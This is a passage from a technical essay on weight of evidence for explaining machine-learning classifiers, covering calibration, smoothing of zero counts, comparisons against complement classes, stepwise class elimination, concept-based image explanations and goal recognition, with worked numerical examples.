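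If the classifier reports probabilities, we can fix this by counting a patient with an 18% prediction as 0.18 of an ill patient and 0.82 of a well one. The 1,000 patients then include 100 ill ones, 80 of them with a fever, and the weight of a fever is 1.386 again.

### The 2021 test

To find out how much data the second model needs, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used a classifier whose true weights they could compute. They generated datasets with different numbers of features, trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on 1,000 points, and then treated it as a black box. They fitted a second Gaussian naive Bayes model to a separate set of points, varying its size, and compared the model's weights with the classifier's on 10 test inputs.

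The researchers measured accuracy with mean squared error and normalized discounted cumulative gain, a ranking score between 0 and 1 that rewards putting the heaviest features first. They computed the ranking score separately for positive and negative weights and averaged the two. Both measures improved with more fitting points and worsened gradually as the number of features grew. The researchers concluded that a finite sample can give accurate weights even in relatively high dimensions.

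That conclusion is limited because the classifier and the second model both assumed conditionally independent features, which guaranteed that the second model had the right form. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues say they chose this setup to isolate the effect of sample size, and that it does not measure the error from a wrong assumption. That error can be large. If a classifier has learned that the two blood-test columns are copies, a naive Bayes estimator will still count the test twice, however many points it is fitted to.

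An analyst can catch this mistake without knowing the true weights, because the estimated weights should add up to the total weight. Here they add up to 2.772, but the classifier's probabilities imply a total of 1.386. A large mismatch means that something is wrong, though individual weights can be wrong even when the totals match.

### Subtracting one log-odds from another

The other way to estimate a weight is to take the log-odds given some of the features and subtract either the prior log-odds or the log-odds without the feature of interest. This requires no feature likelihoods. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a borrower whose other records imply a 10% chance of default. Her use of revolving credit (mostly credit cards) raises the estimate to 20%. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the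 weight is ln 2.25, or about 0.81.

The difficulty is getting a prediction from only some of a record's features. Chaining the weights of d features in one fixed order requires d − 1 of these partial predictions, besides the full one. Averaging over every order requires one for each non-empty proper subset of the features. That makes 2^d − 2 partial predictions, or 62 for six features and 1,022 for ten.

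Zintgraf and colleagues list three ways to get a prediction without a given feature. One can average over the values it might have had, mark it as unknown, or retrain the classifier without it. The last two come from the 2008 work of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. Few classifiers accept "unknown", and those that do may not treat it as an absence of information. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a tree-based model sends a record with a missing value down branches it learned from other records with missing data, which need not represent an average over the possible values. Retraining is impractical for large image networks. Averaging was slow in 2017, when Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image with only ten samples for each patch.

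For text, the obvious shortcut is to replace a word with a blank, but *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can give misleading weights. A classifier of film reviews gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol cut this to 0.890, which gives the comma a weight of 2.5 bits. The classifier had not been trained on sentences with blanks in them, and networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar input.

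They instead used BERT, a language model, to propose words for the gap, and averaged the classifier's predictions, weighting each by the probability of its word. Putting "not" in the gap would lower the prediction to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average. Across 500 predictions, words that people had rated neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with blanks.

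The probabilities have to be averaged before they are converted to log-odds. If the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, their average is 2, but the average probability is 0.741, which has log-odds of 1.05. Only 1.05 can be used to compute a weight of evidence.

Sudjianto and Burakov compared two ways of making the partial predictions, using simulated credit applicants. They wrote the formula for default risk, so they could compute the true removal weight of each of six groups of features. They ran the simulation five times with 300,000 records each, and their classifier was a sum of many small decision trees. For one estimate, they left out the group in question and trained a separate model on actual defaults. For the other, they trained a model on the remaining groups to predict the full classifier's probability. The second method works because averaging the full classifier's predictions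 over applicants who share the remaining features gives the prediction without the omitted group.

| Feature group | Spread of true weights (standard deviation) | Error, separate model | Error, regression on full model's probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delinquency | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Revolving credit | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Age of credit file | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Recent credit seeking | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
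| Public record | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Instalment debt | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The errors are root mean squares in natural units. The regression did better for every group, partly because it was trained on probabilities, which are less noisy than yes-or-no outcomes. A model trained on the classifier's output also tends to share its errors, and because the weight is a difference, errors that appear in both terms cancel. For instalment debt, the partial prediction's error fell only from 0.211 to 0.202, but the correlation between its errors and the full classifier's rose from 0.74 to 0.90.

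The last row shows that there may be little to estimate. Giving every applicant a weight of zero for instalment debt would have an error of 0.10. The separate model did worse than that, and the regression did only slightly better.

The regression also seems better in principle for explaining a classifier, because both terms then come from the classifier, as they do when an analyst labels inputs with its predictions. Subtracting the output of a model trained on real defaults mixes the classifier's predictions with actual outcomes. But Sudjianto and Burakov tested only an accurate full classifier, and they do not claim that the regression would recover the true evidence from an inaccurate one.

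Both estimates depend on whose records the analyst averages over. Lenders usually see repayment only for loans they approved. In the simulation, an earlier lending policy had approved 69% of applicants and screened out many with heavy credit use or missed payments. Among applicants the current model would decline, the true weights computed for the approved population differed from those for all applicants by 0.54 on average for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency. The weights for file age and instalment debt, the two feature groups the old policy did not use, were the same for both populations.

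### Zero counts

Suppose an analyst estimates likelihoods from a sample of 50 ill patients and 900 others, and a certain rash appears in nine of the others and none of the ill. The estimated likelihood ratio is zero, so the rash has a weight of minus infinity and outweighs every other finding. The data do not justify that, because if 1% of both groups had the rash, a sample of 50 ill patients would contain no case 61% of the time.

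The usual repair, smoothing, adds a small number to every count. With a yes-or-no feature, adding 1 turns 0 out of 50 into 1 out of 52. The constant can decide the answer:

| Added to each count | Rate among the ill | Rate among the others | Weight of the rash for disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00% | −∞ |
| 0.1 | 0.20% | 1.01% | −1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.98% | 1.05% | −0.07 |
| 1 | 1.92% | 1.11% | +0.55 |

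Adding 1 makes the rash count as evidence for a disease in which nobody has seen it. It raises the estimated frequency of the rash more in the smaller group, so here the smaller group's estimate ends up higher than the larger group's.

A better approach is to shrink the estimates towards a sensible baseline. Sudjianto and Burakov also estimated weights by counting among similar applicants, but they shrank each class's local frequencies towards that class's frequencies in the whole sample. With heavy smoothing, the result approaches the ordinary stand-alone weight, whereas shrinking both classes towards one common distribution would bring it to zero. They chose the amount of smoothing by how well it predicted held-out records, rather than by convention. Their method still needed a lot of data. In one run, the error for revolving credit was 0.22 with 100,000 records and 0.62 with 2,500.

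Subtraction can also give infinite weights, when a classifier outputs exactly 0 or 1. Zintgraf and colleagues replaced each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. For two classes, a probability of 1 then has odds of N + 1 to 1, so its log-odds are 6.9 with 1,000 training examples and 13.8 with a million. Sudjianto and Burakov instead kept probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which caps the log-odds at 9.2. The size of a very large weight for a confident prediction may therefore depend more on the cap than on the patient's data.

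Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) use the measure differently in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, to score the explanation tools SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs near one input. Both tools rely on random sampling, so they run a tool many times on one input and use the share of runs that select a given set of features as the posterior probability that this set is the relevant one. If all runs agree, the share is 1 and the weight is again infinite, whether there were ten runs or a thousand. Adding 1 to the counts of agreeing and disagreeing runs would distinguish these cases, giving posterior odds of 11 and 1,001.

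### When a log-likelihood ratio is a weight of evidence

A fitted model always produces a log-likelihood ratio. Whether that number measures evidence depends on whether the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, state the condition in a form that researchers on speaker verification (deciding whose voice is on a recording) had made popular. Treat the ratio l itself as the evidence, and write f1(l) and f0(l) for how often that value really occurs under the hypothesis and under its alternative. The ratios are calibrated if, for every value,

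ln ( f1(l) / f0(l) ) = l

If we treat a log-likelihood ratio as an observation and compute its own log-likelihood ratio, we should get the same value back. For example, a value of 2 should be e² ≈ 7.39 times as common among patients with the disease as among the others. Good's weight of evidence has this property because he defined it with the true probabilities.

The naive Bayes model with the duplicated blood test is miscalibrated. It gives every patient who tests positive a total weight of 2.772, but 80% of the ill and 20% of the others test positive, so the weight should be ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Platt scaling, a common repair, fits a straight line from the model's log-odds to the outcomes in held-out data. Here it would halve the evidence and correct the total. Each column's own weight of 1.386 was already calibrated, so testing features one by one would have missed the error in their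 sum.

If the log-ratios are normally distributed, calibration determines their distributions up to one parameter. Suppose they have mean μ and variance σ² under the hypothesis. Rearranging the calibration condition gives f0(l) = e^(−l) f1(l). Completing the square shows that this is a normal density with mean μ − σ² and variance σ², multiplied by e^(σ²/2 − μ). A density must integrate to 1, so that factor must be 1. Therefore σ² = 2μ, and the mean under the alternative is −μ. This is Turing's variance rule from the 1940s, and it can be used to test a model's calibration. If a model counts all its evidence twice, the mean doubles and the variance quadruples, so the variance is four times the mean instead of twice. Noé and colleagues extend the condition to more than two classes by treating all the log-ratios together as a vector.

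The real frequencies in this test can be those of the classifier's predictions or of the patients' diagnoses. A second model fitted to the predictions might be well calibrated against them but badly calibrated against the diagnoses. That is acceptable for explaining or debugging the classifier, but a doctor who wants to add the weights to her own prior for the patient needs calibration against the diagnoses.

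Calibration also does little to guarantee accurate estimates for any one person. A model that gives everybody a ratio of zero is perfectly calibrated but useless. In Sudjianto and Burakov's credit simulation, the classifier's predicted probabilities were within half a percentage point of the true default rates, on average across ten groups of applicants ranked by predicted risk. But its log-odds for individual applicants were off by 0.20 to 0.23, and by 0.33 to 0.40 among the riskiest tenth. An error of 0.4 is as large as many of the weights an explanation would display.

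## Choosing the alternative when there are many classes

In the clinic example, a patient either had the disease or did not, so evidence against one answer was evidence for the other. When a classifier chooses among flu, a cold, strep throat and pneumonia, each diagnosis has several possible alternatives. A fever may be strong evidence for flu over a cold but almost no evidence for flu over strep throat, so we can't interpret its weight without specifying the alternative.

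Most explanation methods don't state the alternative. As Alvarez-Melis and colleagues pointed out in 2019, an explanation of why a classifier read a digit as a 9 usually has to be taken as explaining why it chose 9 over every other digit. The alternative is then the complement, meaning every class except the one being explained. One can also compare the class with just one other, or rule out the other classes in stages, one set at a time.

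Whatever the alternative h′ is, the weight of e for h against h′ is

woe(h/h′ : e) = ln ( P(e | h) / P(e | h′) )

This is Good's measure for someone who already knows that either h or h′ is true, because h′ is then the negation of h.

### The complement depends on the mix of rivals

Suppose a rash occurs in 50% of patients with disease A, 90% of those with B and 10% of those with C. The weight of evidence from the rash for A is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 against B and ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61 against C. Neither number depends on how common the diseases are.

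The weight against the complement depends on how many patients have B and how many have C. P(e | not-A) is the frequency of the rash among all patients with either disease, so it is an average of 0.9 and 0.1, weighted by the number of patients with each.

| Share of B among patients without A | Rash among patients without A | Weight of the rash for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 26% | +0.65 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
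| 80% | 74% | −0.39 |

The same rash counts for A in a clinic that sees a lot of C and against A in a clinic that sees a lot of B. Each weight is correct only for the clinic where it was computed. This weakens one of the main arguments for weight of evidence, that it keeps the evidence separate from the base rates. When A is compared with its complement, all the other diseases combined, the weight doesn't depend on A's own base rate, but it still depends on the relative base rates of the other diseases. A display that shows A's prior log-odds next to the weights doesn't show those relative rates.

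### Weights against a complement do not add up

Suppose the patient also has a fever, which occurs in 50% of patients with A, 10% with B and 90% with C. The three diseases are equally common, and within each disease the rash and the fever are independent, as naive Bayes assumes. On its own, the fever has a weight of zero for A, just like the rash. Someone who adds the two zeros will conclude that A still has its prior probability of one third.

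Counting patients gives a different answer. Among 100 patients with each disease, 25 with A, 9 with B and 9 with C have both symptoms. The probability of A given both symptoms is therefore 25/43, or 58%, and the true total weight is ln(0.25/0.09) = 1.02.

The sum is wrong because the first symptom changes the proportions of the other diseases among patients without A. Of those patients, 90% of the ones with a rash have B, which rarely causes a fever. The frequency of fever among patients who have the rash but not A is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the weight of the fever given the rash is ln(0.5/0.18) = 1.02. If the rash comes first, the chain rule gives the rash 0 and the fever 1.02. If the fever comes first, the values are reversed. Averaging over both orders gives each symptom 0.51.

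There is a formula for the size of the error. Let b1 and b2 be the frequencies of the two symptoms in a rival disease, and take means over the rivals, weighted by how common they are. Then

true total − sum of separate weights = ln ( mean(b1) × mean(b2) / mean(b1 × b2) )

The sum understates the evidence for A when the two symptoms point to different rivals, as in this example, and overstates it when they point to the same rival. For example, a second symptom with the same frequencies as the rash would also have a weight of zero, but the true total for the pair would be ln(0.25/0.41) = −0.49.

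When the alternative is a single class, it has no mix of classes that can change. Against B, the rash has a weight of −0.59 and the fever has a weight of +1.61, which add up to the correct total of 1.02. Against C, the rash has a weight of +1.61 and the fever −0.59, so the total is the same.

For a naive Bayes classifier, the remedy for complements takes little computation. The program recomputes the mix of rival classes after each feature and uses the new mix to weigh the next one. *FastWoe*, a Python library for computing weights of evidence, compares each class with all the rest when there are three or more, and also offers weights conditioned by Good's chain rule.

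### A summed score for house prices

Simple addition is easy to find in published work. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for judging whether a house will sell for a low, medium or high price. It follows evaluative AI, Tim Miller's proposal that a system should give evidence for and against the user's hypotheses instead of a recommendation. The user picks a price class, and the tool shows the weight of each of six features for that class against the other two, computed with Gaussian naive Bayes.

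Le and colleagues define the total weight for a class as the sum of these separate weights. They add that when all classes have the same prior, a system can predict the class with the largest total. This would be right for the true total, because with equal prior log-odds, ranking classes by weight is the same as ranking them by posterior. But the sum differs from the true total and can rank the classes differently.

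In a hypothetical example, a house is old and has good construction. Among low-priced houses, 90% are old, compared with 35% of medium-priced and 10% of high-priced houses. The shares with good construction are 10%, 35% and 90%, respectively. The three classes have equal priors, and age and construction are independent within each class.

| Price class | Probability of both features | Posterior | True total weight | Sum of separate weights |
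| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.09 | 30% | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Medium | 0.1225 | 40% | +0.31 | −0.71 |
| High | 0.09 | 30% | −0.17 | −0.45 |

"Medium" is the most probable class and the only one with evidence in its favour, yet it has the lowest sum. Classes in the middle of a scale are especially prone to this. Age counts slightly against "medium" because many cheap houses are old, and construction counts slightly against it because many expensive houses are well built. The sum doesn't account for how few cheap or expensive houses are both old and well built.

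Le and colleagues also give the standard rule of choosing the class with the highest posterior, which gets this house right. A user who adds up the displayed weights in their head could still choose the wrong class, although people in the experiments decided more accurately with these weights than with a recommendation. The researchers balanced their data so that each price class had 640 houses, which is unusual for a real market. A weight for "medium" is therefore calculated as if cheap and expensive houses were equally common, and it would be different in a district with few expensive houses.

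A designer who wants one number per feature that adds up across features can average the pairwise weights. "Medium" has a total of 0.31 against "low" and 0.31 against "high", so its average is 0.31. The averages for the other two classes are both −0.15. Under naive Bayes, pairwise weights add up across features, so their averages do too. With equal priors, the most probable class always has the highest average. Unlike a pairwise weight, the average does not measure a change in any log-odds.

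### The same problem in the expert systems of the 1970s

The difficulty predates machine learning explanations. In 1976 Richard Duda, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described how rule-based programs could update the odds of a hypothesis by multiplying them by likelihood ratios. PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program, used this method. It assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent both given the hypothesis and given its negation.

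In 1981, Pednault, Zucker and Muresan concluded that if both assumptions hold for every member of a set of three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, no evidence can change the probability of any hypothesis. If they were right, the Bayesian part of PROSPECTOR, strictly applied, could not have used evidence to update its probabilities.

Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, showed that the theorem was false. His counterexample has three equally likely hypotheses and two pieces of evidence. The first piece of evidence has probability 1/2 whichever hypothesis is true. The second is certain under the first hypothesis and impossible under the other two. All the independence assumptions hold, yet observing the second piece of evidence makes the first hypothesis certain. Glymour traced the mistake to an algebraic error in a theorem published in 1972, which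 Pednault and his colleagues had relied on. His example was rather special because one piece of evidence ruled out two hypotheses completely, and he said he did not know whether the claim would hold if no hypothesis's probability ever fell to zero.

Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed that it would not. He kept the coin toss and gave the second piece of evidence probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 under the three hypotheses. This evidence still changes the hypotheses' probabilities but rules none of them out. Johnson also proved that, under these assumptions, at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis, which is close to the original claim.

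The proof is short. Let q be the prior of one hypothesis H, let a1 and a2 be the probabilities of the two pieces of evidence under H, and let p1 and p2 be their overall probabilities. Independence given H and given not-H implies

(P(e1, e2) − q a1 a2)(1 − q) = (p1 − q a1)(p2 − q a2)

Multiply this out, cancel the term in q² and add up the equations for all n hypotheses. The result is (n − 2) P(e1, e2) = (n − 2) p1 p2. With two hypotheses this says only that zero equals zero. With three or more, it means that the two pieces of evidence are independent overall. Putting p1 p2 in place of P(e1, e2) in the equation for H leaves

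q (p1 − a1)(p2 − a2) = 0

So if q is not zero, at least one piece of evidence is exactly as probable under H as it is overall, which makes its weight for H zero.

For classifiers, this means that separate weights against the complement can add up for every class and every subset of features only if no class has more than one feature with a nonzero weight. A classifier for house prices or diseases does not meet this condition. Johnson's example, which does, is an odd case with four hypotheses. One piece of evidence separates the first two hypotheses and has no bearing on the other two, while the second piece does the opposite.

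Johnson recommended keeping the assumption that pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and dropping the assumption that they are independent given its negation. In his example, two instruments with independent errors measure the same quantity. Once the true value is known, one reading gives no information about the other. If we know only that the true value is not 7, the readings are closely related, because both are near whatever the value is. Glymour reports that Judea Pearl and Jin Kim had already argued for the same choice. Naive Bayes also assumes independence only within each class, so naive Bayes classifiers are sound here. It is a mistake to treat the complement of a class as another class and assume independence within it too.

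### Ruling out classes in steps

A more practical objection to the complement arises when there are many classes. Weighing one disease against 999 others combined groups diseases that have little in common, and weighing it against each of them separately would take 999 explanations. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead proposed a sequence of comparisons, modelled on how a doctor might say that a fever rules out a cold, then that chills suggest pneumonia over bronchitis. The 2021 version works as follows.

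1. Start with all k classes.
2. Choose a set U of the remaining classes that includes the predicted one.
3. Compute the prior log-odds of U against the other remaining classes, and the weight of each feature (or group of features) for U against them, given the features before it.
4. Show the user these numbers and their total. Discard the classes outside U, and go back to step 2 unless only the predicted class is left.

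(The pseudocode printed in 2019 carries forward the classes outside U instead, which would throw away the prediction at the first step.)

If the classes have a natural grouping, step 2 just looks up the group that contains the prediction. In the flu example of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, which uses made-up data, the first comparison is between viral and bacterial diseases, and the second is between flu and the other viral diseases. The evidence is very strong in the first comparison and weaker in the second, which shows the user that the model was confident the disease was viral but less confident it was flu.

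Without a natural grouping, the algorithm picks the set with the highest total weight minus a penalty for its size:

score(U) = woe(U / remaining classes outside U : x) − R(U)

R(U) is proportional to some power of the difference between the size of U and half the number of remaining classes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A set that keeps nearly every class would lead to many small steps, and a set that keeps only the prediction would again compare it with all the other classes at once. If each step halves the classes, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of k, so 8 classes need three steps and 1,000 need about ten. Choosing U requires only total weights, not a likelihood model.

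A notebook from the 2021 user study shows a full sequence for a news article. A random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) assigned the article to "business", one of six categories, with a probability of 0.75.

| Step | Kept | Ruled out | Prior log-odds | Total weight | Posterior log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | business, social media, world | entertainment, lifestyle, tech | 0.03 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
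| 2 | business, social media | world | 0.02 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| 3 | business | social media | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.92 |

The posterior log-odds correspond to probabilities of 0.880, 0.977 and 0.872. Each is the probability that the article belongs to the kept set, given that it belongs to one of the classes remaining at that step, so their product is the classifier's 0.75. The weights of the three steps cannot be combined in a similar way. They add up to 6.62, but the weight for "business" against all five rivals together is about 2.6, given that 6,258 of the 33,510 articles are business articles. Users who add weights across steps, as the display leads them to do within a step, will greatly overestimate the evidence.

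The size penalty affected the order. The classifier gave "world" a probability of 0.02, so ruling out that category alone at the first step would have had a weight of about 2.80, compared with 1.96 for the even split in the table. But such an uneven split gets the full penalty of 1, which lowers its score to 1.80, slightly below the even split's score.

### Who chooses the partition

A penalty that never exceeds 1 cannot guarantee even splits, because a single very implausible class can outweigh it. Suppose a patient's only recorded symptom is a fever, which occurs in 90% of flu cases, 10% of colds, 80% of strep throats and 80% of bacterial pneumonias, and the four diseases are equally common. The classifier predicts flu with a probability of 35%. Grouping flu with either strep throat or pneumonia, against the other two diseases, gives a weight of 0.64. Ruling out only the cold gives a weight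 of 2.12, or 1.12 after the penalty, so the algorithm rules out one class instead of two. With a thousand diseases, many of which fit the patient much worse than the others, the sequence could be far longer than ten steps. The 2019 version avoids this problem by letting the analyst set the strength of the penalty, but the analyst then has to choose a value.

The fever's weights depend heavily on who draws the groups:

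| Partition | Weight of the fever in step 1 | Weight of the fever in step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viral or bacterial, then flu or cold | −0.47 | +2.20 |
| Severe (flu, pneumonia) or mild (cold, strep throat), then flu or pneumonia | +0.64 | +0.12 |
| Chosen by the algorithm: cold or not, then flu or the other two | +2.12 | +0.12 |
| One step, flu against everything else | +0.46 | |

All four explanations are correct, and all lead to the same 35%. In the first, the fever is evidence against a virus and then strong evidence for flu. In the second, it is mild evidence for a severe disease and hardly distinguishes flu from pneumonia. Doctors who each saw a different explanation could form quite different ideas of how the fever affected the prediction.

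The algorithm's choice is also biased toward the prediction. At each step it picks the comparison with the strongest evidence for the predicted side, less the penalty, so it would never have shown the −0.47. This suits a user who wants to know which other classes the model ruled out most easily. A user who is checking whether the prediction is wrong needs nearly the opposite, and I expect a fixed medical grouping to serve them better, even when some of its steps come out negative.

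Grouping classes doesn't remove the problems of comparing against the complement either, because both sides of a comparison can now be mixtures. If flu makes up 80% of viral cases instead of half, the fever's weight for a virus changes from −0.47 to −0.08. Separate naive Bayes weights don't add up to the total in these steps, and only a step that compares two single classes avoids the problem. The notebook by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues uses naive Bayes weights and switches on an option called "total_woe_correction", which presumably reconciles the separate weights with the classifier's own total.

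They acknowledge in their tutorial that grouping diseases by severity or by contagiousness would give different sequences, and they left a comparison of partitioning methods to later work. Some of the more experienced participants in their study were wary of the breakdown because a program had produced it.

Users of such tools could also choose the comparison themselves. Le and colleagues' tool lets them choose the hypothesis, but the alternative is always its complement. A doctor who suspects strep throat would learn more by comparing flu with strep throat. The fever's weight for flu would then be 0.12, and she would know to look for a different symptom or order a throat swab.

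## Evidence from feature groups, images, actions and text

A fever is convenient evidence because it is one measurement and doctors know what it means. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, almost none of which mean anything on their own. Good's definition allows evidence to be anything that has a probability under each hypothesis, including a block of measurements, a patch of pigment on a mole, a player's move in a game or the result of an experiment. The source of those probabilities varies from case to case, as does what has to be independent for the weights to add up.

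### Blocks of features

Suppose a hospital sorts each patient's measurements into vital signs (V), blood tests (B) and scans (S). The chain rule works for blocks as it does for single features:

total weight = woe(h : V) + woe(h : B | V) + woe(h : S | V, B)

The middle term, for example, is

woe(h : B | V) = ln ( P(all blood results | h, vital signs) / P(all blood results | not-h, vital signs) )

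None of this requires the blocks, or the features within a block, to be independent. Grouping also removes some arbitrary choices. If both copies of the duplicated blood test are in block B, the block gets the test's 1.386, so no one has to choose how to divide it between the columns. The two hormones that are informative only together can go in one block for the same reason. The blocks still need an order, but six blocks have only 720 orders, so a program can average over all of them.

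Scoring a block of features together requires estimating their joint probability. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, and most of them will not appear in a sample of 100 ill patients. Using naive Bayes within the block instead removes the benefit of grouping, because it counts the two copies of the blood test separately again, for a total of 2.772.

Positive and negative weights can also cancel within a block, and the block's total doesn't show this. Suppose a patient has a fever, with weight +1.386, and a slow pulse, with weight −1.386, and the two signs are independent in both groups. The block of vital signs weighs zero, as it would for a patient whose vital signs are all uninformative. The difference matters if the thermometer turns out to be faulty, because without the temperature reading the first patient's block would weigh −1.386, while the second patient's would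 still weigh zero. Grouping can also reveal evidence. Ten independent signs with weights of 0.25 would each miss the ±2 threshold for display, but a block containing them would weigh 2.5.

One could flag cancellation by printing the sum of the weights' absolute values, which Good used in place of Keynes's amount of evidence. For the patient with the fever and slow pulse, this sum is 2.772, while the net weight is zero. Unlike the net weight, the sum depends on how the analyst divides the block. In the earlier example of the skin thermometer and the warm room, the total weight was 0.667. Taking the skin reading first gives weights of 1.000 and −0.333, so the absolute values sum to 1.333. Taking the room first gives 0.667 and 0, so the sum is 0.667 and there appears to be no cancellation.

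### Concepts in images

The square patches that Zintgraf and colleagues removed from images are also blocks, but dermatologists don't reason in terms of square patches. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) instead calculates the weight of evidence that concepts such as "regular pigmentation" provide for or against a hypothesis the user selects. It finds these concepts with either of two existing methods.

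The first, the Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Model, uses a bank of named concepts, which someone has to label on the training images or transfer from another labelled dataset. The second, Invertible Concept-based Explanation, needs no labels. It finds patterns that recur in a neural network's internal activations and shows each one as a region of the image, which the user must interpret. Named concepts are easier to understand, but a sign missing from the bank cannot count as evidence.

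With either method, the program reduces the image to a short list of concept scores c1, c2 and so on. It can then weigh each score as the house-price tool weighs the age of a house:

woe(h : c_j) = ln ( P(c_j | h) / P(c_j | not-h) )

Conti and colleagues describe a 2025 follow-up by Le, Miller and others, *From evidence to decision*, in similar terms. It extends the method from tables to images by extracting concepts, with and without labels, and computing their weights for a target hypothesis.

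The likelihoods here describe the concept detector's scores, which can differ from what the lesion actually shows. Suppose 60% of melanomas and 15% of harmless moles have irregular pigmentation, so seeing it has a weight of ln 4 = 1.386 for melanoma. A detector finds it in 80% of the lesions that have it and wrongly reports it in 20% of those that don't. It therefore reports irregular pigmentation in 56% of melanomas and 29% of moles, and the weight of a report is ln(0.56/0.29) = 0.66. Someone who sees only the report should use 0.66, but a dermatologist who can clearly see the pigmentation should use 1.386.

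Adding up concept weights requires the concepts to be independent, both given the diagnosis and given its alternative. Medical concepts often aren't independent. An asymmetrical mole is likely to have an uneven border too, so adding separate weights would count some of the evidence twice. With more than two diagnoses, the complement causes the same problem as it did for house prices. Concepts also leave out some of the evidence in an image. By the chain rule, the total weight of an image is the joint weight of its concepts plus the weight of everything else in the image, given those concepts. If the classifier's output implies a total of 4 and the concepts jointly account for 1.5, the remaining 2.5 comes from evidence that isn't in the explanation.

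Le and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a user could multiply each concept's weight by a factor for its importance. For example, a clinician judging a skin image could discard dense hair by setting its factor to zero. If hair is independent of the other concepts, this is the same as leaving it out of the evidence, but a factor of one half has no such interpretation. Although hair has no bearing on cancer, it can obscure the edge of a mole, which makes an uneven border score weaker evidence. Setting the hair's weight to zero does not reduce the border score's weight to account for this.

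Parola, Alfeo and Cimino (2026) look for concepts in explanations of an image classifier. Their explanations are saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. As Conti and colleagues describe the method, it measures the presence or absence of concepts in an explanation and computes their weight for a set of target predictions. With T for that set, this amounts to

woe(T : c) = ln ( P(c in the explanation | prediction in T) / P(c in the explanation | prediction not in T) )

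Suppose wheels appear in 70% of explanations when the classifier predicts a vehicle and in 5% when it predicts anything else. The weight is ln(0.70/0.05) = ln 14 ≈ 2.64. A developer can infer from this that the classifier attends to wheels when it predicts vehicles, but the weight would be just as large if all those predictions were wrong.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) scores concepts without using likelihoods. It takes the difference between a classifier's raw scores for two classes, called the logit margin, and attributes it to concepts. Most classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the margin equal to the log-odds of one class against the other. Subtracting the prior log-odds gives the image's total weight of evidence for one class over the other. But a concept's share of the margin need not be the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

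The method also breaks each concept's score down by class, which guards against the cancellation that affects blocks. If stripes add 3 to both the "tiger" and "zebra" scores, their effect on the margin is zero, the same as for a concept that neither class uses, but the breakdown distinguishes the two cases. One limitation is that each class has its own set of concepts, so there is no common list for comparing all the classes.

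### Actions as evidence for a goal

Goal recognition means using an agent's actions so far to infer what it is trying to achieve. In *Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023) treat each action as evidence for one candidate goal over another. In their running example, an agent on a grid of 45 cells has three possible destinations, g1, g2 and g3. It moves right seven times and then up once.

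The probabilities come from Mirroring, an algorithm that uses a planner (a program that finds efficient sequences of actions). For each goal, the planner finds the best route from the start and the best route that begins with the moves already made. The more closely the two match, the more probable the goal. The published numbers fit a simple version of this comparison, which divides the first route's length by the second's and rescales the results to sum to 1. This formula would give the published numbers if g1 were six moves from the start and each move from the fifth onwards added two moves to the trip.

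The first four moves lie on a best route to all three goals, so they favour none of them. From the fifth move on, the agent is heading away from g1:

| Move | Score of g1, with g2 at 1 | P(g1) | P(g2) | Published weight for g2 over g1 | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth, right | 6/8 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sixth, right | 6/10 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Seventh, right | 6/12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
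| Eighth, up | 6/14 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

Until the eighth move, g2 and g3 are equally probable. That move also gives g2 a weight of 0.18 over g3.

The last two columns differ because of the formula. Alshehri and colleagues compute the weight of an action o_i as

woe(g/g′ : o_i | O) = ln ( P(g | O_i) / P(g′ | O_i) )

where O_i is every action up to and including o_i. They assume that all goals start out equally probable, which removes the prior. But under Good's rule, the weight of the eighth move given the first seven is the change it makes in the log-odds, so the log-odds after the seventh move have to come off as well. Without that subtraction, the formula gives the combined weight of all the moves so far. A longer version, *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* by Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), prints the probabilities behind the first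 three weights and keeps the same formula.

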